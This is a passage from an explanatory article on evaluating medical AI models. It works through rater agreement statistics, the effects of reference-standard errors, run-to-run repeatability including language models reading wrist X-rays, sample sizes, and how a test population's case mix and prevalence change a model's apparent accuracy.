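The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater gives each answer. The two specialists agreed on 78% of teeth and had a kappa of 0.56, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50%: (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56.

Kappa can be much lower when the task calls for more judgement. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists a kappa of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for clinicians identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports. It also notes that doctors don't agree on the definition of sepsis.

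They also tested how such disagreement affects a model. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 sets of patient readings from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 sets of readings from a different database. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, so a patient's rating depended heavily on which consultant had labelled the training data. Training on so few cases probably exaggerates the effect, and the models didn't closely reproduce even their own consultants' ratings. But all 11 learned from identical readings, so the consultants' differing labels are the most likely reason the models disagreed.

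### How teams settle disagreements

The simplest way to combine several raters' labels is a vote. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three people labelled 1,018 images. All three agreed on 47%, and a two-to-one majority decided nearly all the others. The raters were an experienced colorectal surgeon, a trainee surgeon and a medical graduate student, so the trainee and the student could outvote the experienced surgeon. Voting also loses information about how doubtful a case was, because a two-to-one label looks the same as a unanimous one in the finished dataset.

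Sylolypavan and colleagues found that majority voting among their consultants consistently produced models that performed worse than the best available. Counting only the votes of consultants whose ratings a model could learn to reproduce usually gave better results. This remedy is slightly worrying because a consultant who follows a crude rule is easier to imitate than one who considers the whole patient.

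Other teams settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a more senior colleague. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists settled five of their disputed cases by discussion and sent the other seven to a third specialist. For data-protection reasons, the third specialist saw only the written summaries given to the language models, not the X-rays, and so labeled the hardest cases with less information than the first two had.

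In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, all three experts agreed on 70 of 115 cases, and a senior expert set the final label. The final label matched the majority every time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the senior expert had access to the other three experts' labels before deciding.

Whichever method a team chooses, it should report how much the raters agreed before any disagreements were resolved. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* calls formal reliability testing "not applicable" because its reference standard was a consensus. But three radiologists had first read every X-ray independently, and those readings are enough to calculate their agreement. In Alkhattab and Bokhary's review, only 17 of the 44 studies gave an agreement statistic for their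 own labels.

### What wrong labels do to a model's score

Suppose that 10,000 people take a test and 10% of them have the disease. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to miss a person with the disease whether or not the reference standard does, and equally likely to flag a healthy person whether or not the reference standard does.

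| | Reference standard says disease | Reference standard says no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease (1,000) | 800, of whom the model flags 720 | 200, of whom the model clears 20 |
| Does not have it (9,000) | 180, of whom the model flags 18 | 8,820, of whom the model clears 7,938 |
| Total | 980, of whom the model flags 738 | 9,020, of whom the model clears 7,958 |

The apparent sensitivity is 738 / 980, or 75%, and the apparent specificity is 7,958 / 9,020, or 88%. The apparent sensitivity is 15 points below the model's true sensitivity, mainly because the reference standard wrongly labels 180 healthy people as ill. The model correctly clears 162 of them, and each one counts as a missed case. Even a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of only 82% here, because it would flag 800 of the 980 people labeled ill.

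Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formula. With p for prevalence, Se and Sp for the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR for those of the reference standard, it becomes:

apparent sensitivity = [p × SeR × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR) × (1 − Sp)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)]

apparent specificity = [p × (1 − SeR) × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × SpR × Sp] / [p × (1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × SpR]

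Prevalence appears in both lines. Textbooks often treat sensitivity and specificity as unaffected by how common a disease is, but Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that this no longer holds when the reference standard makes mistakes. The formula gives these results for the same model and the same reference standard:

| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
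|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 90% |
| 10% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 88% | 76% |

Label errors alone could make a model look far less sensitive in a screening clinic than on a benchmark with many sick patients.

Researchers who know the reference standard's error rates can use them to correct a test's apparent accuracy. In one of Sherwin's examples, a test on 110 patients has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80%. If the reference standard's own sensitivity and specificity are 90% and 85%, the test's corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If they are 75% and 90%, Sherwin gives the corrected figures as 85% and 100%, but the formula puts the specificity at 101.5%. Specificity can't exceed 100%, so the assumed error rates can't be exactly right for those 110 patients. Corrections like this can show how much errors in the labels could matter, but they need error rates that researchers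 seldom know well.

### When the model and the labels share mistakes

A clinician and a model are unlikely to make independent errors when they look at the same picture. If a tooth's root hides a small lesion, both will probably miss it, and the benchmark will count their shared mistake as a correct answer.

*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* accounts for this by adding a covariance, which measures how far two sets of results move together. Among people with the disease, the chance that both tests are positive becomes Se × SeR + covariance, and a similar term applies to people without it. In the example with 10,000 people, the covariance can range from 0 to 0.08 among the ill and from 0 to 0.018 among the healthy. The apparent sensitivity rises from 75% to 88% when both covariances are halfway along their ranges, and to 100% when both are at their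 maximum, although the model still misses one ill person in ten.

A correction that assumes independent errors would then make the estimate worse. In the halfway case, Sherwin's method would turn the apparent 88% into a "true" sensitivity of about 106%. A sensitivity above 100% is clearly an error, but a smaller correlation could inflate the figure without anyone noticing.

In a worked example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test detects only half of the people who are ill and never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference test's, but 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who are ill. Foody shows that even a classifier no better than a coin toss can score fairly high if it shares enough errors with the reference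 standard.

Blind spots shared by the labels and the model are a serious concern in the dental research. Of the 44 AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, 34 took their labels from the same image the model saw or didn't make the labels' source clear. When researchers compared dental imaging with tissue from human jaws, a three-dimensional scan (cone-beam CT) revealed 89% of the diseased roots, but a single digital X-ray revealed only 27%, so a model that matched an expert reader of such X-rays perfectly could still miss most of the disease.

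One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference standard was two people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that used cone-beam CT as the reference standard. The studies used different patients, and the first covered only 60 teeth while the second covered 339, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary rightly present the comparison as an illustration, not as proof.

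Labels from expert readers don't always inflate scores. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled eight studies that used panels of at least two experts and seven that used other reference standards. Average sensitivity was 92% in the first group and 90% in the second, a trivial difference given the uncertainty. One plausible reason is that X-rays show most broken bones well but early inflammation inside a jaw badly. It is therefore worth finding out how much of the disease a type of image can show before trusting labels based on it.

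### When raters agree with each other but not with the reference

*Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation* (De Menezes, Malaspina and colleagues, 2026) used three different prompts to have a language model describe 40 X-rays of impacted lower molars, producing 120 reports. A specialist radiologist had already written a reference report for each X-ray, and the researchers marked five features of every AI report right or wrong against it. Two dental practitioners also marked the same features by looking at the X-rays, without seeing the reference reports.

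One of the features was the tooth's position relative to the canal that carries the nerve of the lower jaw. On this feature, the two practitioners gave the same mark to 85% of the reports, but each matched the mark based on the radiologist's report in only 37.5%. The practitioners agreed with each other on 102 reports and, because every mark was either right or wrong, we can calculate that they both contradicted the radiologist on 66 of those.

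Even the 85% agreement may mostly reflect the practitioners' willingness to accept what the AI had written. The paper's agreement coefficients imply that they accepted about 90% of the AI's statements about the canal, whereas the radiologist's reports supported 37%. Two people who each accept 90% of statements will agree about 82% of the time by chance.

The radiologist could still have been wrong. There was only one radiologist, and a flat X-ray can't always show whether a root touches the canal. De Menezes and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists spotted probable contact more often than general dentists did, which slightly favours the radiologist. A three-dimensional scan would have settled the question better than a third opinion on the same X-ray.

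### What to repeat when testing the model

A tester can check a model's consistency by giving it the same input several times. This matters for chatbots, which normally choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. The test is nearly useless for an ordinary image classifier, which usually returns the same number every time.

A harder test is to give the model a second image of the same patient from the same visit, in which the angle, lighting and focus have changed but the disease hasn't. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) shows two photographs of one woman's cervix taken on the same day. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer), the paper's model gave the first photograph 0.01 and the second 0.98, so either score alone would have made the model look almost certain.

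A change of device or operator is even harder for a model to handle. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (Parham, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) tested software that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. The developers had trained it on a large archive of images from other cameras. On photographs from a Samsung phone, its results were close to random. Retraining with photographs of 20 women from each category did not fix the problem, but 40 from each category did. Parham and colleagues estimate that collecting that many could mean screening several hundred to several thousand women in every new setting. The nurses who took the photographs were highly experienced, so the study can't show how well the software would work on photographs taken by a beginner.

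### Working out kappa for the Zambian photographs

After the retraining, Parham and colleagues compared the software's readings of two phone photographs of each of 920 women, taken at the same visit.

| | Photo B normal | Photo B indeterminate | Photo B precancer or cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A normal | 377 | 67 | 15 | 459 |
| Photo A indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 | 264 |
| Photo A precancer or cancer | 8 | 19 | 170 | 197 |
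| Total | 441 | 261 | 218 | 920 |

The two readings match in 377 + 175 + 170 = 722 women, which is 78.5%, or 79% as Parham and colleagues round it.

The number of women expected to agree by chance in each category is the row total times the column total, divided by 920. This gives 459 × 441 / 920 = 220 women in the normal box, 75 in the indeterminate box and 47 in the precancer box. These add up to about 342 women, or 37.1%, so κ = (0.785 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.66.

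Unweighted kappa treats a change from normal to indeterminate the same as a change from normal to precancer. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights and three categories, a one-step difference gets half a point and a two-step difference gets none. The 67 + 56 + 33 + 19 = 175 one-step differences add 87.5 points to the 722 exact agreements, so the observed score is (722 + 87.5) / 920 = 0.880. Scoring the chance table the same way gives 0.575, so the weighted kappa is (0.880 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.72.

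Some researchers use squared weights, which give three quarters of a point for a one-step difference and would raise the figure to 0.78. Two papers that report kappas of 0.78 and 0.66 could therefore be describing equally reliable software. The usual verbal labels don't help much either, because a kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" on one popular scale and "moderate" on another.

For a woman who has two photographs taken, the table is more informative than any kappa. If the software reads one photograph as precancer or cancer, it has an 82% chance of reading the other the same way, a 12.5% chance of calling it indeterminate and a 5.5% chance of calling it normal. If it reads one as indeterminate, it will read the other as indeterminate only two times in three.

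For 23 of the 920 women, or one in 40, the software classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer or cancer. A clinic that relied on the software would treat these women or send them home depending on which photograph the nurse used. The software didn't affect anyone's care in this study, and Parham and colleagues intend it for use with a test for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which would prevent some of these reversals from changing treatment. It would still be sensible to take more than one photograph and to have a rule for conflicting results.

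### When the output is a number

Kappa suits categories. For a model that outputs a risk or a severity score, sorting the numbers into categories first throws information away. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the real differences between patients with the variation between repeated readings:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance of repeated readings)

If patients' predicted risks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and repeated readings of one patient have a standard deviation of 5, the ICC is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. In a clinic where patients are more alike and their risks have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the ICC falls to 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.50. The model's repeated readings vary no more than before, but that variation is now as large as the differences between patients.

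Bland-Altman limits of agreement estimate how far apart two readings of the same patient are likely to be. They are the average difference between the two readings across patients, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. In the example, the limits are about −14 and +14 percentage points in both clinics, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them. If a clinic offers treatment to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, a patient whose first reading is 22% could easily have a second reading below the threshold.

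Limits of agreement and the ICC can also treat a constant shift differently. If a new scanner adds 10 points to every patient's risk, the limits of agreement move up by 10 points. The consistency version of the ICC ignores the shift because the differences between patients stay the same, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. If a paper reports "ICC 0.95" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the figure accounts for such a shift.

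The analyst should also plot each difference against the average of the two readings, because the size of the differences may vary across the scale. In the Zambian study, differences were small for clearly normal and clearly abnormal photographs and largest in the middle of the scale, where the software was choosing between categories. A single pair of limits of agreement would overstate the software's variability on the easy cases and understate it on the borderline ones.

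| Output | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Categories with no order, such as types of tumour | Kappa |
| Ordered categories, such as mild, moderate and severe | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| A number used to tell patients apart or rank them | Intraclass correlation, with the version stated |
| A number that a clinician will act on for one patient | Bland-Altman limits of agreement |

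### Language models and broken wrists

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, showed five language models X-rays of 50 broken wrists. They asked each model five times, in a new chat each time, whether there was a fracture, whether it extended into the joint, and whether the pieces were out of place (displaced). They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers that uses the average agreement between all pairs of runs.

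| Model | Fracture: sensitivity | Fracture: kappa | Joint: accuracy | Joint: kappa | Displacement: accuracy | Displacement: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 0.621 | 52.4% | 0.782 | 70.4% | 0.653 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 72.0% | 0.464 | 55.6% | 0.376 | 65.2% | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | about 0 | 54.8% | 0.551 | 69.6% | 0.398 |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.6% | 0.130 | 53.6% | 0.081 | 34.8% | 0.089 |
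| ERNIE 5.0 | 46.0% | 0.122 | 51.6% | 0.150 | 52.0% | 0.154 |

The table covers the model versions available in March 2026, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can do. But it shows how much a model's results can vary between runs. ERNIE 5.0 found 30% of the fractures in its first run and 74% in its third, so a study that ran the model only once could have reported either figure.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers about the joint, with a kappa of 0.782, but only 52.4% of them were right. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 62% of the time. A doctor who repeated the question as a check would usually have received the same answer and might have become more confident in it without good reason. De Menezes and colleagues found the same problem with their simplest prompt. With that prompt, statements about the nerve canal fell into the same category in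 92.5% of repeated runs, but only 17.5% were correct. With their most elaborate prompt, accuracy rose to 77.5% but repeatability fell to 52.5%. They acknowledge that how they categorized the answers may have affected the repeatability figures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost every fracture, yet its kappa in the table was about zero, which normally means agreement no better than chance. It missed one fracture in one run, so 249 of its 250 answers were "yes". All five runs agreed on 49 X-rays. On the other, four runs answered "yes" and one "no", so 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs agreed. The observed agreement is therefore (49 + 0.6) / 50 = 0.992. But when 99.6% of answers are "yes", the expected chance agreement between runs is also 0.996² + 0.004² = 0.992. The numerator of kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, so it is almost exactly zero.

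Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It arises here because every wrist in the study was broken, so a good model had to give the same output every time. The data therefore can't distinguish a model that recognises fractures reliably from one that labels every X-ray as a fracture. Adding normal X-rays would be the best solution.

Gwet's AC1, another coefficient, estimates chance agreement differently and would be about 0.99 for Gemini's fracture answers. But AC1 can be too generous. It would be about 0.82 for the two dental practitioners who accepted nearly everything, compared with a kappa of about 0.2. When one answer dominates, printing the full table of answers is safer than relying on either coefficient.

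### How unreliability limits validity

Inconsistent readings limit how accurate a model can be, although consistent readings can still be wrong. For 198 women in the Zambian study, the software gave different readings of two photographs. Each woman's true condition was the same in both, so at least one of the two readings must have been wrong. That makes at least 198 wrong readings out of 1,840, so the software's accuracy across these photographs was at most 89%, whatever the reference standard.

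Numerical scores have a similar ceiling. If the random errors in the model's scores and in the outcome measure are unrelated, then:

highest correlation anyone can observe = √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcome measure)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the correlation can be at most √0.48, or about 0.69, even if the model would predict the outcome perfectly without the noise. So a low correlation between a benchmark and a clinical outcome might come from a poor benchmark, a noisy model or careless records of the outcome. Measuring the reliability of each helps to tell these causes apart before anyone spends money on a new model.

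### Making a model steadier

Lemay and colleagues tried a fairly simple way to reduce the variation in a model's results between images. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and average the slightly different results.

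The team tested this on knee arthritis, cervical screening, breast density and an eye disease of premature babies. Across the models that sort images into categories, the share of patients who got conflicting results fell by an average of 7 percentage points. The limits of agreement, measured as a percentage of the whole scale, narrowed by an average of 16 points. For the model that separated normal cervixes from precancer or cancer, the share of women who got conflicting results fell from 23% to 13%, and accuracy rose from 73% to 75%. More than about 20 runs per image brought no further benefit.

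Lemay and colleagues think ordinary training partly causes the instability, because it rewards a network for choosing one category with high confidence. A small change in lighting can then move a borderline image's score from one end of the scale to the other. Averaging many runs tends to put the score in the middle, which is appropriate for a borderline image.

The method didn't consistently help regression models, which predict a position on a continuous scale. For the eye disease, it raised the share of patients with conflicting results from 16% to 47% in one model. The knee results are also weak evidence about repeated X-rays, because the dataset had only one image of each knee and the "second" image was a mirrored copy of the first. The team trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Above all, averaging removes only the random part of a model's error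 and leaves any constant error in place.

### How many cases and repeats are enough

The number of cases a study needs depends on how precisely it has to estimate agreement. If the true agreement is about 80%, a study needs roughly 60 patients to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, 250 to get within 5 points, and 680 to get within 3. De Menezes and colleagues had 40 X-rays, so their repeatability of 52.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 37.5% to 67.1%.

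Estimating kappa precisely takes more cases than people tend to expect. With 920 women, the confidence interval around the unweighted kappa of 0.66 runs from about 0.62 to 0.70. With 100 women, it would have run from about 0.53 to 0.79. With 50, it would have run from about 0.48 to 0.84, which is too wide to distinguish mediocre software from good software.

Studies need the most cases to detect reversals that are rare but dangerous. One in 40 Zambian women had one normal photograph and one that suggested precancer or cancer. At that rate, a study of 50 women would have a 28% chance of finding no reversals. As a rule of thumb, if a study of n patients finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so 300 patients without a reversal would rule out a rate much above 1%.

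When a model nearly always repeats itself, asking it again about the same patient adds much less information than asking about a new one. Güler and colleagues had 250 answers from each model to each question, but only 50 wrists. Claude's kappa for the joint question was 0.782, so its 250 answers carry about as much information on its accuracy as 60 answers about 60 different wrists. The study's confidence interval for that accuracy, from 46% to 59%, treats all 250 as separate and is therefore too narrow, as Güler and colleagues partly acknowledge. Testing 125 wrists twice each would have given a better estimate of overall accuracy from the same number of answers.

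Repeating one case many times helps catch an occasional harmful answer. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of its replies to a question, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sensible plan is to run a large set of cases two or three times each and a small set of high-risk cases 30 times or more, and to explain these numbers in the report, which is an item on the GRRAS checklist for reliability studies.

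## Comparing the test population with the patients to be served

Sound labels and a consistent model make a score trustworthy for the patients in the test set, but those patients may not resemble the ones in a particular clinic. A model's accuracy can change with case mix, which is the make-up of a patient group by age, severity, other illnesses and alternative diagnoses. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external validation, advises researchers to test a model on the population and in the setting where they plan to use it, but notes that most studies use whatever data are convenient.

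### What to compare

A hospital can start by comparing its own figures with the study's entry rules and table of patient characteristics. The comparison is fairest when the hospital's figures cover every patient who would have received the test over a recent period.

| Feature | What to compare | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who could enter the study and whom it left out | A study that dropped blurred images had easier material than a clinic will have |
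| Age and sex | The whole distribution as well as the average | A disease can look different in older and younger people |
| Severity | The shares of early and advanced disease | Advanced disease is usually easier to detect |
| Alternative diagnoses | What the people without the disease had instead | A healthy person is easier to clear than someone with a similar-looking illness |
| Prevalence | The share of people tested who have the disease | It largely determines the PPV |
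| Equipment | Makers, models and settings | The model may respond to the machine |
| Referral route | Who sent the patients, and after which tests | Each referral filters out people who look well |
| Calendar time | The years covered and the length of follow-up | Practice changes, and longer follow-up finds more cases |

P-values are a poor guide to how different two groups are because they depend on the number of patients. With 50,000 people in each group, an age gap of three months could be statistically significant. A standardised difference instead divides the gap by the typical spread within the groups:

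for an average: d = (mean₂ − mean₁) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

for a percentage: d = (p₂ − p₁) / √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2)

Tailor, Kopinski and colleagues give enough detail to work these out in *Predicting Choroidal Nevus Transformation to Melanoma Using Machine Learning*. Their model predicts which choroidal nevi, benign moles at the back of the eye, will turn into uveal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye. They developed it on 2,356 nevi from Wills Eye Hospital and tested it on 514 from the Mayo Clinic. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

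| Characteristic | Wills | Mayo | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years, mean (SD) | 71.1 (16.0) | 65.8 (16.7) | −0.32 |
| Male | 37.0% | 38.3% | 0.03 |
| Diameter in mm, mean (SD) | 4.7 (3.2) | 6.5 (3.4) | 0.53 |
| Thickness in mm, mean (SD) | 1.5 (0.7) | 1.1 (0.8) | −0.51 |
| Dome-shaped | 32.6% | 71.6% | 0.85 |
| Fluid under the retina | 6.6% | 23.7% | 0.49 |
| Orange pigment | 4.3% | 15.4% | 0.38 |
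| Low reflectivity on ultrasound | 1.2% | 21.2% | 0.67 |
| Turned into melanoma | 3.8% | 7.4% | 0.16 |

By a common rule of thumb, a difference beyond 0.1 in either direction is worth examining, and only sex is within that limit here. The paper reports p-values of 0.07 for shape and 0.67 for orange pigment, but the counts imply values far below 0.001. A reader who checked only the printed p-values would have missed the largest difference in the table.

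The bottom row shows that 56% of the nevi at Mayo had at least five years of follow-up, compared with 24% at Wills. Some of the difference in melanoma rates may therefore come from how long the doctors watched the nevi.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that 10,000 people take the test.

| | Half have the disease | 2% have the disease |
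|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 200 |
| True alarms | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alarms | 500 | 980 |
| PPV | 90% | 16% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns by the usual measures. But in the second column there are so many healthy people that a 10% error rate among them produces five times as many alarms as the disease does. With p for prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

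At 2% prevalence, the model's specificity would have to be about 98% for half the people it flags to have the disease. Its negative results are more reliable, since only 20 of the 8,840 people it clears have the disease.

Test sets with equal numbers of sick and healthy cases are convenient because rare cases are slow to collect. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) lists a study of eye tumours that used 200 benign and 200 malignant images. Uveal melanoma affects about 5 to 10 people per million each year in the United States and Europe. A positive predictive value (PPV) from a half-malignant test set would be almost meaningless in a general eye clinic, where malignant cases are far rarer.

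### Easy cases and healthy controls

Correcting the PPV for local prevalence helps only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new patients, and they often don't. This variation in a test's performance between groups of patients is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most diseases lie on a continuum and that tests make most of their mistakes near the dividing line. A study that compares very sick people with very healthy ones has hardly anyone near that line. In the paper's example, a pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

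In their invented example, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At 10% prevalence, the positive predictive value is 78% using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. A doctor who relied on the first study could therefore prescribe far too many antibiotics, even after adjusting for prevalence.

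Real studies make similar choices of controls. One system in the review by Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on a dataset of 33 people with eye melanoma and 150 healthy people. Labeling everyone healthy would have been 82% accurate. Another study's model used fundus photographs to separate small melanomas from nevi, the harder distinction that eye specialists face. It had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 81% on outside patients. The studies used different kinds of image, so the controls don't explain the whole gap in performance, but only the second result is much use for judging how a model would handle the decision a specialist has to make.

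### Why sensitivity and specificity change between settings

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between two well-chosen samples. Suppose diabetes means a true fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more, and the blood test has some random error. In a population with low glucose overall, most people with diabetes are just above 7.0, so the test misses more of them. Most people without diabetes are far below 7.0, so the test rarely flags them by mistake. Moving the test from a hospital to a general population would therefore lower its sensitivity and raise its specificity.

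Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found across 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests that sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where disease was more prevalent. They left out studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence, these ratios would imply about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

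These are averages across very different tests, and the direction is less certain for sensitivity. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, also found that specificity tended to be lower at higher prevalence, but they saw no consistent pattern for sensitivity. They had only 23 meta-analyses, compared with 552 for Murad and colleagues. Disease severity probably explains part of the link with prevalence, since patients in specialist clinics tend to be sicker. Errors in the reference standard can also produce a link, because the effect of wrong labels on measured sensitivity and specificity depends on prevalence.

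*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) offers a theory of whether AUROC or calibration should change when the mix of patients changes. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings that the model uses. If a new clinic has more sick people but they resemble the sick people elsewhere, the AUROC stays the same and calibration gets worse. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics usually cause the later outcome. If a new clinic has older patients but the risk at a given age is the same, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated and the AUROC changes.

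A diagnostic model can be badly miscalibrated when the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the test set. A model calibrated on a test set in which half the patients have the disease might give a patient a 90% risk, or odds of 9:1. At 2% prevalence, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:49, so the patient's odds fall to 9:49, a risk of about 16%.

Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 external validations of heart disease models. Relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data didn't allow a similar test of calibration. The theory also assumes that sick people look alike in every setting, which the spectrum effect contradicts. It can help evaluators decide what to check first, but it doesn't guarantee that a diagnostic model's AUROC will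 hold.

### Measuring the overall difference between two groups

A table of standardised differences shows each characteristic separately, so it can miss unusual combinations, and it gives no overall verdict. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, proposed a way to get one:

1. Combine the patients from the development and validation datasets, keeping the model's predictors and the outcome for each patient.
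2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which dataset each patient came from. Debray and colleagues call this the membership model.
3. Calculate the membership model's AUROC. If it is 0.5, the two groups are indistinguishable on these variables. If it is 1, the variables identify every patient's dataset.
4. Use the original model to calculate every patient's linear predictor, the weighted sum that it converts into a risk. Compare the mean and the standard deviation in the two datasets.
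5. Measure the original model's AUROC and calibration in the validation dataset.
6. Interpret that performance in light of the differences between the groups. If the patients are similar, the study has tested reproducibility. If they differ, it has tested transportability, the ability to work on a different but related population.

The mean of the linear predictor shows how high the predicted risks are overall, and its spread shows how varied the patients are. In the model Debray and colleagues used for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg), the linear predictor starts at −5.02 and adds points for each risk factor. A woman whose only points are the 0.67 for having no leg injury gets −4.35, a risk of 1.3%. A man with no leg injury, a swollen calf and an abnormal clotting test gets −0.06, a risk of 48.5%. Patients who differ this much are easier to rank, so the model will look good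 at ranking in a clinic with many patients like each of these.

| | Development | Validation 1 | Validation 2 | Validation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Had a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership model's AUROC | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Clot model's AUROC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
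| Approximate true risk when the model predicts 20% | 20% | 13% | 19% | 32% |

(The last row follows from the study's estimates of average calibration.)

Validation 1 was an external validation, but the membership model could barely distinguish its patients from those in the development group. The clot model's AUROC of 0.76 is therefore evidence of reproducibility, but little evidence of how the model performs on other kinds of patient. Validations 2 and 3 were harder tests, and the AUROC rose in both. Debray and colleagues had expected this because the linear predictor varied more in those datasets.

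The calibration figures show that the membership model is not enough on its own. Validation 1 had nearly the same mix of patients, yet the prediction model overestimated their risk. In Validation 3 it underestimated risk considerably. Something other than the model's predictors must have differed, such as an unrecorded risk factor or how doctors selected patients for testing.

The membership model can detect differences only in the variables it includes, and a high AUROC doesn't show that a difference matters. If one hospital records weight in pounds and the other in kilograms, the model could separate the datasets almost perfectly. With many variables it can also overfit, so it is safer to calculate its AUROC on patients not used to fit it. The method normally needs individual records from the development study, which other researchers may not have. Debray and colleagues therefore want developers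 to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor.

### When an outside test raises the score

The eye melanoma model had an AUROC of 0.864 on the 20% of Wills nevi kept for testing and 0.931 on the Mayo patients. The higher figure at Mayo does not by itself show that the model works better in new hospitals than at Wills.

Tailor and colleagues suggest that referral explains the rise. Wills serves a large community population as well as referred patients. Mayo's eye cancer service mainly sees high-risk nevi referred by other doctors, while lower-risk ones often stay with other clinicians. Tailor and colleagues also attribute the rise to Mayo's higher rate of melanoma, but a higher rate alone raises the PPV without changing the AUROC. The greater variety among the Mayo patients is a better explanation. Fluid under the retina, a warning sign, separates patients better when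 a quarter of them have it than when almost none do.

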